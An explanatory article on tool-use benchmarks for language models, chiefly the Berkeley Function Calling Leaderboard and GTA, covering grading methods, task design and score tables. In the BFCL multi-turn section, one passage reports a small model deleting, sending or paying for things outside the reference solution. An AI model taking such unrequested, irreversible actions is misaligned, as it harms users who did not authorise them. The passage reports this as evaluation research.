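# Tool-use benchmarks with implicit steps, real tools and multimodal inputs: why models score lower on them than on single-call tests

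## What is a tool-use benchmark, and what does a single-call test check?

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well a large language model operates other software. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it look something up or change something, developers connect it to tools, which are functions that ordinary software can run, such as a web search, a calculator, a file command, or a program that reads text in a photograph. Researchers also call tool use "function calling."

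The simplest tool-use benchmarks are single-call tests, which score one predicted call, or one fixed set of calls, against a reference answer. Harder benchmarks give the model a goal, working tools and sometimes an image, and the model has to work out the steps itself. Models score much lower on these.

### How a model uses a tool

A developer first describes each tool by giving its name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and a list of its arguments with their types (text, number, list and so on). The harness, which is the software around the model, puts these descriptions into the prompt together with the user's request. The model then replies either in prose or with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The harness reads this message, runs the tool for the model and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then replies again,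 in prose or with another call. The model that picks each tool and writes the final answer is called the controller.

Many harnesses follow a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation. The thought has no effect outside the conversation and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and shapes the next action. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or, according to the summary of ReAct in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

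*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to route requests to the cheapest adequate model, includes an example of this pattern. A user wants to buy 150 shares of a company at the current market price. The order tool needs a price, and the request contains none, so the model has to call a stock-information tool first. That call returns 457.23, which the model then uses to fill in the order. A model that skips the lookup and makes up a price will still produce a well-formed order.

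### One call, one reference

A single-call test removes the lookup. The case below cuts down a sales-tax item that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce from a benchmark. The tool description reads roughly like this:

```
name:        calculate_sales_tax
purpose:     work out the sales tax on a purchase in a given city
arguments:   purchase_amount (number), city (text), state (text)
```

The user wants to know the sales tax on a purchase of $30.45 in Chicago, Illinois. The expected call is:

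```
calculate_sales_tax(purchase_amount=30.45, city="Chicago", state="Illinois")
```

Every value is in the request, and the test ends with the call. The model never learns what the tax is.

One way to grade the reply is to compare its structure with the reference. A parser converts the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which holds the function name, argument names and values. The tree omits spacing and punctuation, so calls that differ only in layout count as the same. A call fails if it has the wrong function name, a missing argument, text where the tool needs a number, or a value that isn't in the reference. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports that if a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole item.

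A single-call test can reject values that are right but written differently from the reference. "IL" for "Illinois", for example, passes only if the reference lists it. Agarwal and colleagues collected correct calls that had been rejected by the standard checker of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the main benchmark of this kind. One call gave two search keywords in the opposite order, and another left out a page number whose documented default matched the reference. The researchers wrote a more tolerant checker and graded the same replies from GPT-5.3-chat with both. The score rose only from 84.1% to 86.7% on the leaderboard's own 2,351 single-turn items, but from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K, a separate set of 60,000 items. The tolerant checker accepts some phrases because they are close in meaning, so it may let a few wrong values through. The results still suggest that the strict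 rule lowers a strong model's score by a few points on the leaderboard's items and by much more on data its designers did not have in mind.

The other way to grade a call is to run it and check the result. Omitting a default value then doesn't count as an error, and either of two spellings of a state passes if the function accepts both. For online services whose answers change from day to day, the checker tests whether the request was valid and whether the response has the right structure. Running a call can still miss mistakes, since a wrong city with the same tax rate would return the right number. It also requires a working copy of every function. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose structural matching in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* because it scales to thousands of functions.

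### From APIBench to the Berkeley leaderboard

*Gorilla* (2023) introduced APIBench, an early test of this form, along with a model trained to write API calls. The calls loaded pretrained machine-learning models from Torch Hub, Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, which are public collections. The main worry at the time was that models called functions that did not exist, and the results counted these calls separately from other mistakes. With no documentation in the prompt, the Gorilla model got 59% of the Torch Hub calls right and invented a call in 7% of cases.

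Adding documentation to the prompt could raise or lower a model's score. On Hugging Face, Gorilla scored 72% without documentation, 91% with the correct page, and 17% when a keyword search chose the page. The comparison between models was looser there, because the graders only checked whether the other models named the right domain. But the 17% and 91% scores are both Gorilla's, and the difference came entirely from the text that the surrounding software put in the prompt.

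The same Berkeley group then built the leaderboard, usually shortened to BFCL. It was public by March 2024, when Willison (2024) observed in a blog note, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, that the group's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. The first version had four main kinds of item. "Simple" items offer one function and need one call. "Multiple" items offer several functions, and the model must choose the right one. "Parallel" items need several independent calls in one reply, such as looking up the sales tax in three cities. The fourth kind requires both choosing among several functions and making several calls. Agarwal and colleagues count 1,000 of these items. The first version also had irrelevance items, where none of the tools fits and the correct reply makes no call.

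Version 2, released in August 2024, added "live" items built from function descriptions and requests contributed by users, partly to address contamination. *STAR* (2026), a paper on very small function-calling models, warns that public training data may already include the older, static part of the benchmark.

BFCL stopped being only a single-call test with version 3, which Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, announced in September 2024. Version 3 added 800 scripted conversations set in eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Each of the 200 basic conversations has three variants, one that withholds a function for a while, one that withholds a piece of information and one that pads the context. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how the checker works, based on a reading of its code. After each user turn, the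 checker compares the state of the services with the state that the reference calls would have left, and it checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the model's own results. It doesn't compare the calls themselves, so a model isn't penalized for a roundabout sequence of calls if the end state is right. A turn fails if the model makes no call where the reference makes one, which *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) calls the empty-turn rule. The whole conversation fails if any turn fails.

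Version 4 of the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format, according to Gorilla's documentation. It also changed the weights. EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark, lists the agentic categories (web search and memory) as 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations as 30%, the two groups of single-turn calls as 10% each, and irrelevance as the last 10%.

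### Do single calls still separate the best models?

Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on samples from three parts of BFCL. The table gives the results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Single-turn, older items (%) | Single-turn, live items (%) | Multi-turn, scored by turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 96.0 | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.0 | 76.3 | 60.7 |
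| GPT-5-mini | 90.0 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 89.0 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 86.0 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

All eight models score within ten points of each other on single calls (first column) and within 38 points on conversations (last column). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-chat tie on single calls but differ by 15 points on conversations. Kimi-K2.5 ranks sixth on single calls and second on conversations. Each sample has only 100 to 150 items, so a three-point gap near the top of the single-call column could easily be luck, but a 15-point gap on conversations is much harder to attribute to chance.

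No model is near 100% on the live items, and seven of the eight score between 73% and 79%. The models fail on different items: for 94% of the live items, at least one of the eight models passed, so faulty references can't explain most of the failures.

The numbers in the last column understate how hard a full conversation is, because each turn started from a correct history and no model had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. But the harness also required a tool call in every reply, so every model except Kimi-K2.5 kept calling tools until it reached the limit of 21, and an extra call could spoil a turn the model had already solved.

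Other teams have run BFCL's procedure on single models and found the same drop. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scores 95.75% on simple Python calls, 63.5% on basic conversations, 38.5% on conversations with missing information, and 16.1% in one memory category. *TOUMAII* (2026), a paper on training data for tool calls, reports that Granite 4.1 3B, a much smaller model, scores 87% on the older single-turn items, 77% on the live ones, and 23% on conversations.

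The newest conversation scores come from Kovalenko and Redchych (November 2026), who ran only the multi-turn part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages 64.9% over the four variants and Claude Haiku 5.5 averages 49.1%. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, beats both with 70.1%. But on the basic conversations, it deleted, sent or paid for things outside the reference solution about three times as often as Sonnet did. When conversations with such actions or with duplicated changes count as failures, Sonnet leads 59.1% to 53.6%.

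Training experiments suggest that single calls and conversations draw on partly separate skills. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* starts from a model specialised in formal mathematical proofs that had almost lost the ability to call tools, scoring 10.75% on simple Python calls. Training on a hundred examples of tool use in proof-writing brought that score back to 93.5%, close to the ordinary Qwen3-32B, but the model reached only 17.5% on the basic conversations. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one round of fine-tuning lowered a small model's score on the older single-turn items by 57 points but raised its score on the basic conversations by 9.5. These are small or specialised models, and the pattern may be weaker in the largest ones. The proof model's results also show that a high score in the irrelevance category can be misleading. Before retraining, it scored 95.8%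 there, well above Qwen3-32B's 80%, because a model that hardly ever calls a tool will nearly always be right when no call is wanted.

The measured gap also depends on the harness. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved BFCL and six other benchmarks into one shared harness. With BFCL's original software, Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 85.0% on the older single-turn items and 36.3% on conversations, a gap of about 49 points. In the shared harness it scored 79.3% and 61.4%, a gap of about 18 points. A gap also remained for the other model they ran on BFCL.

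### What a single call leaves out

A single-call version of the earlier share order would have to state the price in the request. It therefore wouldn't check whether the model can notice that a step is missing, or carry a number from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments.

A single-call test also doesn't check whether a model can recover from errors. It marks a bad first attempt as wrong and never shows the model the error message. In the multi-turn runs of Agarwal and colleagues, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns contained at least one failed call, after which the model tried something else and succeeded. The test also doesn't check whether the model stops at the right point, because grading begins as soon as it replies. Irrelevance items do test whether the model refrains from calling a tool, but only before any work has begun.

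Single-call tests are still useful. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version in a UK government collection of evaluations, is meant to catch problems with tool calling before a model moves on to more complex tasks. A model that can't fill in the sales-tax call will struggle with longer tasks. But a score of 96% on such calls is weak evidence that a model can handle a request that arrives as a photograph of a receipt, with no mention of which tools to use. GTA (General Tool Agents), a benchmark from 2024, tests tasks of this kind.

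## How is a test with implicit steps, real tools and images built?

The instructions for GTA's annotators include a sample question very close to the receipt case. It comes with a photo of a bill and reads, "How much did I spend on food totally?" The question doesn't mention any tools or steps, but the model has to read the bill, work out which items are food and add up their prices, which come to 10.81.

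*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced the benchmark, which has 229 human-written queries, 252 image files and 14 working tools. Most queries take two to four steps, and the longest take eight. The reference solutions contain 557 tool calls, about 2.4 per query. The first version of the paper listed 728 calls. That count may have included final answers as steps, because the difference of 171 is almost exactly the number of queries with a text answer.

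### What a task contains

Each task has five parts:

- **Files (F):** one or two images.
- **Query (Q):** a request about those images.
- **Tools (T):** the tools that the reference solution uses.
- **Reference tool chain (C):** a sequence of steps s₁ to sₘ. Each step sᵢ = (tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) records a tool, the arguments it received and the result it returned.
- **Answer (A):** the final answer, in a form that software can grade.

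The answer to each of the 156 "objective" queries is a single number or phrase. The answer to each of the 16 "subjective" queries is a short description that people could word in different ways. The other 57 queries are requests for a picture, and their answer field is empty.

The tools fall into four categories.

| Category | Tools |
|---|---|
| Perception | read text in an image (OCR), describe an image, describe one region of it, locate a named object |
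| Operation | draw a box on an image, add text to an image, search Google |
| Logic | calculator, equation solver, plotting, read a mathematical expression in an image, count a named object |
| Creativity | generate an image from text, change an image's style |

GTA's tool categories are loose. It classes counting objects and reading handwritten formulas as logic, although both require looking at a picture. This matters because GTA reports a separate tool-selection score for each category.

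Of the 229 tasks, 147 use two different tools, 50 use three, 15 use four and 17 use only one. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks with numerical answers that can be checked exactly. The model reads text in an image and calculates with it in 65 of these tasks, looks up a fact on the web in 35, counts objects and calculates in 30, and solves an equation in 17. The paper calls the full set of 229 tasks GTA-Atomic, a name now used alongside the original.

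### The egg-box task

In one objective task, the user wants to make twelve servings of a dish and asks how many boxes of eggs to get. The task comes with two images, a photo of an open carton of eggs and a list of ingredients.

Answering requires finding out how many eggs one serving takes, multiplying by twelve, finding out how many eggs are in a box, and dividing. The request doesn't list these steps or identify which image shows the dish and which shows the box. The controller in the reference solution starts with no information about what is in either image, so it has to call a tool to get it.

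| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe the first image | A white cardboard box with "a dozen eggs" |
| Describe the second image | A list of ingredients, probably for a recipe |
| Read the text in the second image | The full list, including "1 egg or egg substitute equivalent" |
| Count "egg" in the first image | 6 |

The controller then answers "2". Twelve servings at one egg each need twelve eggs, and a box holds six. No step calls the calculator, so the model has to do this arithmetic itself.

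The first result in the table is wrong. The carton holds six eggs, which matches both the counting tool's output and the photo's web address. A model that relied on the description and skipped the count would calculate that one box is enough. It would fail the task even though all its calls ran without an error and its arithmetic was right. A single-call test ends with the call, so this kind of mistake can't occur in it.

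How much the model has to work out also depends on the list of tools it gets. Wang and colleagues print an example prompt that offers only image description, text reading and object counting, the same three tools that the egg-box task uses. With that list, a model still has to find the order and the arguments, but it has little chance of picking an irrelevant tool. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 112 of the numerical tasks. It got 10.7% right with all 14 tools on offer and 22.3% with a shorter list fitted to each type of task.

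### How the annotators wrote the queries

The benchmark's designers first wrote 15 sample tasks covering different situations and combinations of tools. Annotators, a mix of researchers and students, then expanded each sample into new tasks. Their instructions were to write, for each sample, six tasks with the same tools in a new setting, two with one tool replaced, and two with tools added or removed.

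One sample shows a photo of an orange and asks how many grams a 23-year-old woman has to eat to meet the recommended intake of vitamin C. Solving it takes image description, web search and a calculator. A new task with the same tools shows a dairy cow and asks how much milk it can produce in 725 days. Another new task replaces web search with object counting and asks about the price of the fruit in a picture. A third adds object counting to the original three tools and asks about the sugar in several bottles of cola.

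GTA's "real user queries" are therefore realistic questions that annotators made up, rather than queries from the logs of a working product. Many of them were based on the same 15 samples, so the 229 tasks are probably less varied than 229 separate user requests would be.

The main rule was that a query must not obviously point to a tool. The instructions ruled out "please describe the image for me" because it points to the image-description tool, and "Please detect the orange" because it points to the object detector. Each task also had to take at least two steps. An objective question had to have one definite answer that didn't depend on a picture generated during the task. For instance, a task that asked for a generated picture of an animal couldn't then ask which animal was in the picture.

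Three annotators with computer science backgrounds then solved the queries with the real tools and recorded every call and result. Each query came with a tool chain generated by GPT-4 as an example of the format, and the annotators had to produce a correct one. The reference chains may still contain some of GPT-4's patterns, such as describing every image before doing anything else.

### Stated and unstated steps

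Multi-step tests with real tools existed before GTA. ToolBench (2023) draws on more than 16,000 real-world APIs, according to *DeepAgent* (2025), and some ToolBench tasks need several tools. But its developers had ChatGPT write the requests, and Wang and colleagues argue that requests written this way tend to spell out the solution.

In one ToolBench example, the user asks for an equation as ASCII art (a picture made of keyboard characters) and then for some text in the same style. The tools are a text-art generator, a list of its styles and an equation renderer. The request mentions nearly all of these functions in order, so the model mostly has to match phrases to tools.

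The example from m&m's, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with images and other media, reads even more like a list of instructions. The user wants an illustration for a children's book, then all the objects in it identified, and then labels added. The tools are image generation, object detection and tagging, in the same order as the sentences.

The third comparison is APIBench, the earlier test of calls to machine-learning models. One of its requests is for a line or two of Python that calls a TensorFlow Hub model to detect the movement of a zoo's animals. The task takes one step, and the word "detect" already suggests an object detector.

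One GTA query is "Convert the table into a statistical chart", with the chart type to match an example image. The solution is to describe the example image to identify the chart type, read the numbers in the table and plot them. The query doesn't mention the first two steps.

This comparison uses one hand-picked query per benchmark, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it. GTA's queries also contain some hints about which tools to use. "Statistical chart" points fairly clearly to the plotting tool, and a request to circle a restaurant on a map points to the box-drawing tool. The wording of such queries usually reveals the last step, which produces what the user asked for, but the model has to infer the earlier steps that gather the information.

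### Two ways to run the test

GTA can run in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model receives the first n steps of the reference tool chain, with their results, and has to produce step n + 1. No tool runs, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. For the egg-box task, a model might receive the two descriptions and the text of the recipe, and the expected reply would be a call to count "egg" in the first image.

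This mode produces four scores:

- **InstAcc** (instruction-following accuracy) is the percentage of steps "executed without errors." Since nothing actually runs in this mode, it presumably measures whether the reply follows the required format.
- **ToolAcc** is the accuracy of the choice of tool.
- **ArgAcc** is the accuracy of the arguments.
- **SummAcc** measures the final answer when the model already has every correct call and result. In the egg-box task, the model would have the recipe and the count of six and would need to reply "2", so the score also covers some arithmetic.

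The definition of ArgAcc is unclear. Wang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of predicting argument names, but when they discuss their results they write that it concerns the value and the format. In the counting call, the tool's description supplies the argument names, "image" and "text", but the model has to work out the values, which are the correct one of two image files and the word "egg". This ambiguity matters because ArgAcc is the lowest of the four scores for most of the models they tested.

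Step-by-step mode shows where a model goes wrong, but it compares each prediction with one recorded route. A model could reasonably begin the egg-box task by reading the text in both images, without describing them first. Its first call would not match the reference, even if its own route led to the right answer.

In end-to-end mode, the model gets the query, the image files and the tool descriptions in a ReAct-style prompt. It chooses and makes its own tool calls, and each step depends on what the previous ones returned. The main score, answer accuracy (AnsAcc), is based only on the final answer. By this measure, GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, which is the benchmark's best-known result.

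End-to-end mode also produces an F1 score for tool selection in each of the four categories. F1 combines precision (the share of the tools the model used that are in the reference set) with recall (the share of the reference set that the model used):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model solves the egg-box task by reading the recipe and counting the eggs, without using descriptions. It has used one of the two perception tools in the reference set. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so its perception F1 on this task is about 0.67, even though its answer is correct. F1 measures how closely a model's choice of tools matches the annotators' choice, so a lower value doesn't always mean a worse solution.

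Other researchers have reused these names for different measurements. In *ReGRPO* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, ToolAcc measures the validity of the tool calls on the same 229 tasks, and a separate score measures whether the model's code ran. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, which is stricter than GTA's rule. Comparing scores from these papers with the original ones requires checking the definitions first.

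### Grading the final answer

For an objective query, the reference lists required phrases and sometimes forbidden ones. An answer is correct if it contains every required phrase and no forbidden ones. The required list can include alternative spellings. The egg-box task, for example, accepts "2" or "two" and has no forbidden list. "You will need two boxes" therefore passes, although a strict comparison with "2" would reject it. "Either 1 or 2 boxes" also passes. A forbidden list can block that kind of hedging, but only if the annotator anticipated it.

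Subjective queries need a different grading method. One shows a beach with a warning sign and asks what the user should avoid doing now, and why. Three annotators each wrote a reference answer, and all three advise against swimming because of the dangerous current or the danger in general. Software turns the model's answer and each reference into lists of numbers, then computes their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of the three similarities is the score.

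AnsAcc covers these two types, 172 queries in all. It is close to a success rate, except that the 16 subjective queries, about 9% of the total, can receive partial credit.

The 57 picture queries don't count toward AnsAcc. They are graded on the tool calls and their arguments, not on the picture. In the restaurant task, the text-reading tool returns each rating on the map with its coordinates, and the model has to pass the coordinates of the highest rating, Trattoria Emilia's 4.6, to the box-drawing tool. This check works well for boxes, since the coordinates decide where the box goes. It is looser when the argument is a description for an image generator, because many different descriptions could produce a suitable picture. Grading the calls also means that a model doesn't lose points when the generator draws poorly.

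### Where "real" has limits

Wang and colleagues wanted to test the controller, not the tools. They discarded a query if a tool mishandled an image while the annotators were building the reference chain, for example because the text reader misread a diagram. This makes a wrong answer easier to attribute to the model, but it also leaves out the blurred photos and text-reader mistakes that are common in ordinary use. A model would therefore probably score lower on a random sample of users' photos than on GTA, even with the same tools.

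The filter let through the egg-box task with a description that doubles the number of eggs, presumably because the counting tool corrected the count later in the chain. End-to-end mode runs the tools again for each model, so a call that worked for the annotators can still fail. The results include a category for failed calls caused mainly by errors inside the tools.

Questions that need a web search also had to have answers that a model couldn't give from memory and that wouldn't change over time. Annotators met both conditions by naming a date or a source. For example, they could ask for a university's place in the 2023 edition of a ranking, but not for its current place. One task shows a photo of a dish and asks how much pork mince it needs according to the BBC Good Food website. The answer is 100 grams, and the annotator had to save the web address and a screenshot as evidence.

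At least one query is ambiguous because it gives a month without a year. The question is how much three men shown in an image would pay in total for one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 SUPER each, at the price on the company's website "in January". The card went on sale in January 2024 at $599, so the expected answer is 1797. GPT-4o searched for January 2023 but still found the right price. Claude 3 Opus also used 2023 and concluded that the card didn't exist yet.

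Fixing the date keeps the answer constant, but the question may stop requiring a search. The 2023 ranking was recent when the annotators wrote their queries in 2023 and 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may well have learned it in training. If a question names a website instead, the answer can change when the site revises the page. The search tool returns the current page while the reference answer stays fixed, so a model that correctly reads a revised recipe would be marked wrong.

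## What have models scored on GTA, and where did they fail?

In July 2024, GPT-4 had the highest answer accuracy on GTA, at 46.59%. GPT-4o followed with 41.52%, and none of the other 14 models reached 25%. These models are now old, but Wang and colleagues also published step-by-step scores and error counts that show where they went wrong.

### The 2024 scores

The first four scores in the table come from step-by-step mode, and the last comes from end-to-end mode. "GPT-4" is the version called GPT-4-1106-Preview.

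| Model | InstAcc (%) | ToolAcc (%) | ArgAcc (%) | SummAcc (%) | AnsAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.19 | 61.40 | 37.88 | 75.00 | 46.59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.42 | 70.38 | 35.19 | 72.77 | 41.52 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.63 | 42.91 | 20.83 | 60.24 | 23.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.75 | 54.40 | 17.59 | 73.81 | 23.44 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.98 | 38.42 | 11.13 | 68.03 | 17.06 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 48.83 | 24.96 | 7.90 | 68.70 | 13.32 |
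| Qwen1.5-14B | 42.25 | 18.85 | 6.28 | 60.06 | 12.42 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 29.77 | 7.36 | 0.18 | 49.38 | 10.56 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 28.67 | 12.03 | 0.36 | 54.21 | 9.77 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 9.05 | 23.34 | 0.18 | 11.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.60 | 36.80 | 4.31 | 69.06 | 8.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.75 | 10.05 | 0 | 51.06 | 7.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 10.56 | 16.16 | 0.18 | 18.27 | 4.00 |
| Yi-34B | 23.73 | 10.77 | 0 | 34.99 | 3.21 |
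| Llama-3-8B | 45.95 | 11.31 | 0 | 36.88 | 3.10 |
| Yi-6B | 21.26 | 14.72 | 0 | 32.54 | 0.58 |

The five commercial models had the five highest scores. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but size didn't predict the order across families. Llama-3-70B scored lower than Qwen1.5-7B, which is a tenth of its size.

The five-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o amounts to about nine of the 172 queries that AnsAcc covers. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, but with so few queries, each score has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The order of the top two could easily be due to chance, though their lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is far too large for chance to explain.

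The lowest scores in the table may overstate the models' ability. Partial credit on the 16 subjective queries can contribute as much as 9.3 points, and six models scored less than that in total. The weakest of them may have answered almost none of the objective queries correctly.

A second overall score, which includes the 57 picture queries, is 44.90% for GPT-4 and 40.05% for GPT-4o. For seven of the open models, this combined score is what they would get by scoring zero on every picture query. Claude 3 Opus's combined score of 14.47% is too low to be right, because its 23.44% on the text answers would by itself give it 17.6% over all 229 queries. Mistral-Large's two scores are inconsistent in the same way. Either some of these figures are wrong or they cover different sets of queries.

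### Better tool choice, fewer right answers

GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 at choosing tools but got fewer final answers right. GPT-4o picked the right tool for about 392 of the 557 calls in the reference solutions, and GPT-4 for about 342. In end-to-end mode, GPT-4o's tools also matched the annotators' more closely in every category except creativity, where GPT-4 did better. For operation tools, such as web search and drawing boxes, GPT-4o's F1 score was 80 and GPT-4's was 65.

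Wang and colleagues attribute this to argument accuracy, where GPT-4o scored 35.19% and GPT-4 scored 37.88%, or about 196 and 211 of 557 calls. That 15-call difference is a weak explanation, especially since GPT-4o chose the right tool 50 more times, and chance explains the result about as well.

The SummAcc scores suggest that models also lose points for reasons unrelated to calling tools. Even when GPT-4 was given every correct call and result, it scored only 75% on the final answers. If SummAcc and AnsAcc grade answers the same way, GPT-4 would still lose nearly half of the 53 points it lost in end-to-end mode even if it made perfect calls. Partial credit on subjective queries explains some of this loss, but there are too few of those queries to explain most of it.

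### Is argument prediction the bottleneck?

Wang and colleagues conclude that argument prediction was the main bottleneck. A model has to follow the format, choose a tool, fill in its arguments and write up the answer, and a failure at any point can spoil the result. They describe overall performance as limited by the weakest of these four step-by-step skills.

In the GTA results, argument accuracy (ArgAcc) is very low. It is the lowest of the four scores for every model in the table, and it has the highest correlation with answer accuracy (AnsAcc). Llama-3-70B beat Qwen1.5-14B on format, tool choice and final summaries, but had a lower ArgAcc and ended up with a lower AnsAcc.

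In the published scores for 16 models, the correlation between ArgAcc and AnsAcc is about 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. ToolAcc, InstAcc and SummAcc correlate with AnsAcc at about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.66. But the models range from Yi-6B to GPT-4, which is better at almost everything, so any skill that improves with general ability would correlate with the final score, whether or not it held the models back. Among the 11 open models, which are closer in ability, the correlation for ArgAcc falls to about 0.67, compared with 0.57 for SummAcc, and that difference means little with so few models.

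All 16 models have a higher AnsAcc than ArgAcc, although the bucket comparison also predicts that none can. GPT-4 got 46.59% of the answers right but 37.88% of the arguments, and Qwen1.5-7B got 10.56% of the answers right but 0.18% of the arguments, which is one call in 557. If every call in a reference solution (about 2.4 on average) had to match and mismatches fell at random, GPT-4 would have solved about one query in ten. That estimate is too low because mismatches probably cluster in the harder queries, but it is far below GPT-4's actual 46.59%.

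Many of the calls that counted as wrong must therefore have been good enough. For example, the annotators' instructions include a sample web search for "Vitamin C content in oranges per 100g". A model that searched for "orange vitamin C per 100 grams" would probably find the same number, but the scoring would reject that search if it compares argument values closely. The same goes for equivalent calculator expressions written differently, or different plotting programs that draw the same chart.

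Another comparison points the other way from the one Wang and colleagues chose, which was between Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-14B. Llama-3-70B beat Qwen1.5-7B on all four step-by-step scores, including ArgAcc, but had a lower AnsAcc. The AnsAcc difference is only about four queries, so it doesn't prove much, but the difference in Wang and colleagues' comparison is only about seven.

A training experiment better supports the claim. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2-Chat-7B with Agent-Flan-7B, a version of the same model fine-tuned with the Agent-FLAN method. This method trains models on examples of tool use in the ReAct format and in JSON, a standard format for structured data that the harness uses for arguments.

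| Model | InstAcc (%) | ToolAcc (%) | ArgAcc (%) | SummAcc (%) | AnsAcc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 30.86 | 16.34 | 0.36 | 47.69 | 3.96 |
| Agent-Flan-7B | 71.60 | 41.11 | 6.82 | 52.88 | 6.45 |

The training more than doubled the scores for format and tool choice, but AnsAcc rose by only 2.5 points. ArgAcc stayed low, partly because the model still wrote some arguments as broken JSON. Agent-Flan-7B ended up close to GPT-3.5-Turbo on InstAcc and ToolAcc, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo had three times its ArgAcc and almost four times its AnsAcc. This is consistent with argument errors limiting AnsAcc, but other differences between the two models, including how well they write the final answer, could also explain some of the gap.

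This evidence makes the claim plausible for the weaker models, many of which hardly ever produced a matching argument. The claim is much less convincing for GPT-4, and the error counts weaken it further.

### What the failed replies looked like

Wang and colleagues sorted the faulty replies of two models by hand or by rule into seven types, under the heading of argument prediction.

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B |
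|---|---|---|
| No action, asks the user for more information | 24 | 0 |
| No action, the reply contains only a thought | 31 | 2 |
| Arguments are not valid JSON | 5 | 118 |
| Several tool calls in one step | 1 | 43 |
| Extra text after the arguments | 0 | 51 |
| Repeats parts of the prompt | 0 | 41 |
| Final answer in the wrong format | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **62** | **260** |

In 55 of its 62 errors, GPT-4 neither called a tool nor gave a final answer. Only five errors were badly written arguments.

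In 24 cases it asked the user for more information, although the query and the image already contained everything it needed. For the question about money spent on food, it might ask the user to list the items on the bill. That could be reasonable in an ordinary chat, where a user might answer, but nobody answers in GTA. The model should have called the text reader.

In the other 31 cases, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and stopped, so the harness had nothing to run. A reply such as "I should first read the text in the image" counts as a failure even though the plan is right.

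A reply with no call has neither a tool nor arguments, so it lowers both ToolAcc and ArgAcc. Calling this an argument problem is misleading, because the model never chose any arguments. A separate breakdown of failed calls by type is consistent with the hand count. Only 4.35% of GPT-4's failures were errors in the format of the arguments, while 70.29% were errors in the format of the whole reply, which presumably include the replies with no action. Most of the remaining 25.36% came from errors inside the tools.

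The 62 errors also account for only part of GPT-4's ArgAcc failures. Its ArgAcc of 37.88% means that about 346 calls didn't match the reference. Wang and colleagues do not state which mode the 62 errors came from. If they came from step-by-step mode, more than 280 of the mismatches were replies that the harness could parse but that differed from the recorded step. Some of those must have been real mistakes, such as sending the wrong image to a tool, and others were probably harmless differences in wording. The published counts don't separate the two, and that breakdown is the main information needed to settle the bottleneck claim for GPT-4.

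Llama-3-8B failed differently. Almost all of its errors were attempts to act that the harness couldn't parse. Nearly half had invalid JSON. Another 43 tried to call several tools at once, which the harness doesn't support, and 51 had extra text after the arguments, which caused the parser to misread them. A more tolerant harness could have parsed some of these replies, but not the 41 that just repeated the prompt.

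The Yi and DeepSeek models called tools often but got the format wrong, and 98% of Yi-6B's failed calls were format errors. The Qwen models made fewer calls, but a larger share of them worked. Claude 3 Opus nearly always got the outer format right, but 83% of its failures were errors in argument format. The exact percentages may be unreliable, since the three shares for GPT-4o add up to 111%.

Low scores could have different causes. Training on the reply format might have helped Yi-6B a lot, while GPT-4 could already produce that format and mostly needed to call tools instead of replying with questions or reasoning alone.

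### Later scores in a different setup

The most visible later scores on the same 229 tasks are higher. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the following results alongside those of its own model, TraceR1. The last column is the share of the model's code that ran without an error.

| Model | AnsAcc (%) | ToolAcc (%) | Code that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
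| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 63.4 | 95.1 |
| TraceR1 (8B) | 56.7 | 65.7 | 87.4 |
| T3-Agent (7B) | 53.8 | 64.6 | 84.3 |
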